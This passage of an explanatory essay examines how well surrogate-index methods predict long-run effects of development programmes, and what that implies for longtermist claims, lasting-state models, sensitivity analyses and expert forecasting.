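The choice of which programmes to follow up could also exaggerate the underestimate. Suppose two programmes have the same early results, but staff notice that participants in one are unusually motivated. If researchers follow up only that programme, its long-run effect will probably exceed what the early data predict. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem on online platforms, where experts may use signals that the surrogates do not include to decide which experiments to continue. Without follow-ups of less promising programmes, it is hard to know which influence is stronger.

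### Can the estimates serve as a lower bound?

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefit. Earlier, in the talk, Bernard expected no bias towards zero and doubted that the estimates could provide a bound. The suggestion is based on the average bias in the nine trials, though the later model of noisy surrogates also gives a theoretical reason to expect some bias towards zero.

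The estimates are too low on average, but any one of them could be too high, so an individual estimate can't be treated as a lower bound. If the biases followed a normal distribution with mean −0.050 and standard deviation 0.089, about 29% of estimates would be too high, and about 13% would exceed the true effect by more than 0.05, nearly half the average trial effect. These figures are approximate because the real distribution has a long negative tail, and they leave out the sampling error in each estimate.

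Treating the estimate as a lower bound is riskiest when a programme's effect fades unusually fast. In the control group, people with higher incomes after four years may still be richer after nine because they have more skill or better connections. If a grant raises income for a few years without changing either, its effect could look more lasting than it is. If a programme does harm, an estimate too close to zero will understate the harm.

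Bernard and his co-authors also mention correcting the estimates by adding back the average bias of 0.05. They note that this requires a new study to be exchangeable with theirs, meaning there is no reason to expect its bias to differ systematically from the biases in the nine trials. This is a strong assumption for a different programme with different surrogates.

Adding a constant is also a problem if the bias is proportional to the effect. A programme that changed none of its surrogates would have an estimate of zero, which the correction would raise to a benefit of 0.05. An estimate of 0.30 would become 0.35, whereas doubling it to allow for a proportional bias would give 0.60. The nine trials do not show which correction is right. Even if the constant were correct on average, the root mean squared error would fall only from 0.102 to 0.089, because adding a constant does not reduce the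 variation between cases.

Reporting more uncertainty would be safer. In *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?*, Bernard, Bryan and colleagues (2024) do this for studies without random assignment. They use 44 development trials to work out how much wider the confidence intervals should be.

### When is the extra precision worth the bias?

The surrogate estimates had standard errors on average 52% as large as those from the trials. Bernard and colleagues suggest that some researchers might therefore prefer the surrogate index even when they have the long-run outcomes.

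A small standard error can mean that the surrogates explain little of the long-term outcome. A model that predicted the same outcome for everyone would estimate an effect of zero, with a standard error of zero. Sigerson and colleagues warn that confidence intervals from a surrogate index can therefore be too narrow, because they leave out any bias from failed assumptions.

Mean squared error puts bias and sampling error on the same scale. Let s be the standard error of the trial's long-run estimate. The trial is unbiased, so its mean squared error is s². For the index, one can add the squared error from bias to the squared standard error:

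0.102² + (0.52s)²

This is smaller than s² only when s is greater than about 0.12, which means a trial of fewer than about 280 people if the groups are equal and people are randomly assigned individually. A trial that small could not reliably detect the average effect of 0.105. In larger trials, the long-run result is the better estimate if researchers have it.

Until the long-run outcomes arrive, the alternative to a surrogate estimate may be little more than a guess. Guessing zero for every programme would give a root mean squared error of at least 0.105, and more because the effects vary. The standard error of the average trial effect was 0.049. If the nine trials had similar weight, their effects probably differed by around 0.15, which would raise the error from guessing zero to about 0.18. A surrogate estimate with a typical bias of 0.10 would clearly be better, provided its own sampling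 error is small.

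## What do the results mean for interventions aimed at the far future?

The trials in Bernard's papers follow people for 5 to 20 years. Longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, often think in centuries or much longer periods. In the talk on the Colombian results, Bernard gave two reasons to start with the shorter span: effects over 10 or 20 years matter in themselves, and researchers should show they can predict over 10 years before anyone trusts predictions over 100.

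Deworming shows why the shorter span matters. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommended deworming charities mostly because of one randomised trial, which found effects on adult income and food consumption 15 years after treatment. The discussant at the talk added that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates often depend on whether an effect lasts 5 years or 20. If a programme raises income by the same amount each year, an effect that lasts 20 years brings four times the benefit of one that lasts 5. Deworming's effects also seemed to vanish before they reappeared, so relying on medium-run results can be misleading.

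The discussant also explained Bernard's term "marginal longtermism", which means encouraging people to look somewhat further ahead than they do now. For example, a funder who judges programmes by their results after one year might start considering results after ten. The funder could do this without accepting any claim about the distant future.

### Does failure at ten years imply failure at a hundred?

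Bernard's 2020 paper argues that if we cannot predict the effects of our actions 10 years ahead, we probably cannot predict them 100 years ahead either. The evidence came from Bogotá, where the surrogate index missed effects about 10 years ahead when it used only school records. In the talk, Bernard concluded that people should be sceptical of strong claims about effects in 50 or 100 years.

There is a good case for this inference. A cash transfer today could affect incomes in 2126 only through businesses the recipients start, their descendants and the wider economy. A survey of the recipients would miss most of these paths. Conditions also change, so a school certificate that leads to a good job now may be worth little in a century.

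But distant outcomes are sometimes easier to predict than near ones. We can be more confident that a healthy 75-year-old will be dead in a hundred years than about whether they will be alive in ten. Similarly, if most programmes' effects eventually fade, a prediction of "close to zero" may be more accurate at 100 years than at 10. The inference is therefore strongest against claims that a particular effect will last, which are the claims longtermists need.

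The results from the nine trials also weaken the premise. The index partly worked, recovering about half of the average effect, and the data were insufficient to tell whether its performance got worse with time.

Bernard later tried to measure the decline. In *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, a post for Rethink Priorities, he used predictions from eight of the nine trials and added 0.047 standard deviations to each to remove their average bias. He then compared predictions of the same effect made different numbers of years ahead. The squared error grew by 0.0009 for each extra year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0013 to 0.0031.

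He put this figure into a model by Duncan Webb, in which someone combines a prediction with a prior, meaning what they believed before they saw it. Bernard's prior has an average effect of zero and a variance of 0.054, which is the variance of the real effects in the trials. The noisier the prediction, the closer the person should stay to zero. At a distance of t years, the share of the predicted effect that they should believe is

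w(t) = 0.054 / (0.054 + 0.0009t)

This gives 86% at 10 years, 38% at 100 and 6% at 1,000. The decline is gradual, but other assumptions about the noise give very different results:

| Assumption about noise | Years until the share falls to 10% | Years until it falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Grows steadily, central estimate | 561 | 6,168 |
| Grows steadily, upper end of the confidence interval | 158 | 1,735 |
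| Grows faster and faster | 68 | 337 |
| Grows more and more slowly | 13,276 | 484,318 |

The introduction to Bernard's post gives 1,600 and 18,000 years for the central estimate, which conflicts with these detailed results.

Bernard calls it "heroic" to assume that a trend seen over 20 years continues indefinitely. The confidence interval for the growth in noise includes zero, and if the noise did not grow, the share would never fall. The result also depends on the prior having the same variance at every distance. Bernard thinks people are probably more uncertain about distant effects even before they see a prediction. If that uncertainty grew as fast as the noise, the share would stay constant. A commenter on the post argued for the opposite assumption, that our actions have smaller effects in the very distant future, which would make the share fall faster.

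The formula also implies that a prediction over zero years has no error. But the errors in the eight trials had a standard deviation of 0.133, or a variance of about 0.018, and noise variance growing by 0.0009 a year would take about 20 years to reach that level. Most of the error therefore seems to have little to do with how far ahead the predictions reach.

Even if the central estimate is right, the far future still matters. Suppose someone predicts that an action will bring one unit of benefit every year for a million years. The discount reduces the total from a million units to about 600, of which about 60 come in the first century. The later years still contain about nine times as much value as the first century, compared with about 10,000 times as much without the discount. It is harder to say whether anyone has good grounds for predicting a benefit that lasts so long, and trials of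 cash transfers cannot provide those grounds.

### Effects that last because a state lasts

Many longtermists want to prevent human extinction, which would be permanent, so they don't rely on tracing gradual effects through the centuries. Bernard considers this objection in the same post and points to a 2022 model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. In models of this kind, an action helps move the world into a stable state, such as one with a much lower risk of extinction, and the benefit continues until some outside event ends that state.

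In the simplest version, the outside event has the same probability r of ending the state each year. The state then survives for t years with probability (1 − r)ᵗ, and its expected length is about 1/r years. This calculation doesn't require a forecast of incomes or schooling in 2126, so if the surrogate index fails to predict university enrolment ten years ahead, that is little evidence against the argument.

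However, the argument now depends on r, which is also very hard to estimate. If r is one in a thousand, the state lasts about 1,000 years on average, and if r is one in a million, it lasts about a million. The chance that it survives its first ten years is 99% in one case and 99.999% in the other, so a decade of observation would barely help to tell them apart. Someone who gave the higher risk a 99% probability and the lower risk 1% would expect the state to last

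0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years

More than 90% of this comes from the possibility with a 1% probability. Bernard notes that the parameters of such a model are much harder to estimate from data than the parameters of his own model.

Under the argument from lasting states, longtermists don't need to predict later centuries in detail, but they still need to predict what their actions will do in the first decade. For example, they need to estimate whether a treaty would reduce the risk of extinction over the next ten years, and researchers have no control group of other civilisations to compare with ours.

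### What would the method need over a century?

To predict a programme's effects in 2126, researchers would need an observational sample that links measurements from around 1926 to outcomes today. Old censuses might record schooling and occupation, but they are unlikely to include test scores or children's social skills. Most of the people in those censuses have died, so the outcome would have to be something like their descendants' income or the prosperity of their town. The surrogates would also have to capture how the programme's effect passes between generations.

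Even with such records, comparability would be doubtful. A century-long prediction would require the relation between schooling in 1926 and prosperity in 2026 to hold between schooling in 2026 and prosperity in 2126. The method cannot predict effects on extinction, because no dataset contains a case of human extinction.

One reader of the 2023 paper objected online that it did not address very long horizons, although it came from an institute concerned with global priorities. The reader wondered how the method would perform over 100 or 1,000 years and suggested trying it on studies in economic history. Bernard agreed that this was a natural extension. He had looked for suitable datasets during his doctorate but lacked the capacity to do the work, and he invited others to try. Such a test would be weaker than the one in the nine trials because historical events are rarely randomly assigned,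 so if the surrogate estimate disagreed with the historical one, either could be wrong.

Such a long horizon is also a problem for the library of surrogate indices that Athey and colleagues propose, because each entry requires an observed long-run outcome. Researchers could build a library for 10-year effects from existing trials, but for 100-year effects they would have to wait a century after the first trials.

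A library also needs many trials. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes treating each past experiment as one observation and regressing its long-run effect on its short-run effects. This relaxes surrogacy and comparability, because the relation has to hold only for the average effects of experiments, not for individual people's outcomes. The regression needs at least as many experiments as short-run measurements, and usually far more. With nine trials, it could estimate at most nine weights, and the estimates would be very imprecise.

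Sigerson and colleagues describe a further problem with this kind of regression. If a treatment group happens to contain unusually motivated people, both its short-run and its long-run results will look good. Across many experiments, such chance differences produce a correlation between estimated short-run and long-run effects even if no treatment had any effect. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each experiment's participants at random and estimating the short-run effect from one half and the long-run effect from the other.

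Their experts also warned against applying an index to a different kind of experiment. Suppose that in past data, people who use a website after 7 days tend to use it after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on day 7, which would raise the surrogate without making anyone more likely to keep using the site. An aid programme could similarly raise measured attendance by paying children to attend school on the day of the survey.

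### What can researchers do when they cannot check the assumptions?

Researchers can at least calculate how wrong an estimate might be. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026) assume comparability but allow surrogacy to fail. They choose a value for how strongly treatment and the long-run outcome are related among people with the same surrogates and covariates, then estimate the effect it implies. Zero means surrogacy holds, and a positive value means treated people do better than controls with the same surrogates and covariates.

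Suppose four people have the same surrogates and two of them were in the treatment group. The observational sample suggests that such people have outcomes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but researchers don't know who will get which. Under surrogacy, the treated and untreated pairs both have an expected average of 2.5, so the difference is zero. Without that assumption, the treated pair could get 3 and 4, for a difference of 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, or 1 and 2, for a difference of −2. Repeating this for every combination of surrogates gives the largest and smallest effects compatible with the data.

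Fan and colleagues applied the method to a programme in Pakistan that gave productive assets to very poor households. They used measurements after two years, including consumption, food security and borrowing, to predict the value of household assets after three. Without assuming surrogacy, the effect could be anything from a loss of $131.80 to a gain of $148.80. On their scale, where 1 is a perfect positive relation, a value of just 0.032 was enough to make the estimate significantly greater than zero. This prediction was only one year ahead. Over a century, the surrogates would probably explain less of the outcome, which would widen the range.

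The range is more useful if researchers can rule out part of it. If treated people do at least as well as controls with the same surrogate values, the surrogate estimate is the smallest possible effect, apart from sampling error. This gives a clearer justification for Bernard's suggestion to use the estimate as a lower bound, but researchers would have to defend the assumption for each programme.

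Other methods are meant to correct the bias. In *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, Hung and Chen account for hidden causes of both the surrogates and the outcome, such as ability or parental ambition. Their method needs two proxies, measured characteristics that reflect the hidden cause. One must have no separate link to treatment or the surrogates, and the other must have no separate link to the long-run outcome. Researchers can then use the proxies to estimate how much of the relation between surrogates and outcome comes from the hidden cause.

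Hung and Chen tested this on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, by predicting earnings in year four from earnings and employment in years two and three. The trial found a gain of $15.30 a week. The standard surrogate index gave $7.05 and the new method $16.43. They suggest that the standard index did not distinguish people who earned little early on because they had less ability from people who earned little because they were spending time in training that would raise their earnings later.

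These numbers make the improvement look more certain than it is. The new estimate has a standard error of $7.92, so the standard index's $7.05 is within its margin of error. The method assumes that one of the proxies, a high-school equivalency certificate, affects early earnings only through the hidden cause, but employers may well reward the certificate itself. It also assumes that no part of the effect bypasses the surrogates, so it can't correct for the unmeasured paths that probably explain much of the bias in Bernard's trials.

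Technology companies have far more experiments to learn from, with large online platforms running at least 10,000 a year. The standard problem for Sigerson and colleagues is to use a 7-day test to predict how a change will affect the number of daily users six months later. Most of the experts thought that effects rarely change sign. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

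In one exception, Facebook removed some quality checks for a random group of users, whose activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. The experts concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. If companies with thousands of experiments still need long ones to check predictions over months, a few trials are a weak basis for predictions over a century.

### Can people predict the effects instead?

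Forecasters can make predictions without any surrogate data. Most research on forecasting is about predicting what will happen, such as who will win an election. Bernard instead asked people how much difference a programme would make, and compared their answers with the results of seven trials that had measured effects at least five years after treatment. The completed study included 511 people and 25,980 forecasts of short- and long-run effects.

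In a 2023 progress report for Manifund, which had funded part of the work, Bernard wrote that experienced forecasters, academics and lay people were all overconfident. The experienced forecasters were the best calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence came closest to how often they were right. They scored better than academics when judged on the whole range of effects they thought likely, but their central guesses were no more accurate. He had wanted 30 experienced forecasters but recruited fewer, partly because $50 an hour was too little to attract many others.

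Both forecasters and academics did better than lay people, but neither group consistently beat simple benchmarks. Advice on forecasting and extra details about the programmes had no detectable benefit.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied a larger set of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, whereas the surrogate index underestimated them. The average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger, so DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts towards zero and giving more weight to accurate forecasters. More confident people were less accurate. Academics were more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field did not help.

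Older long-range forecasts offer little evidence on whether people can predict further ahead. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters had rarely stated their confidence in numbers. Most of the forecasts also had no simple baseline for comparison, so even a correct one might have been easy to make.
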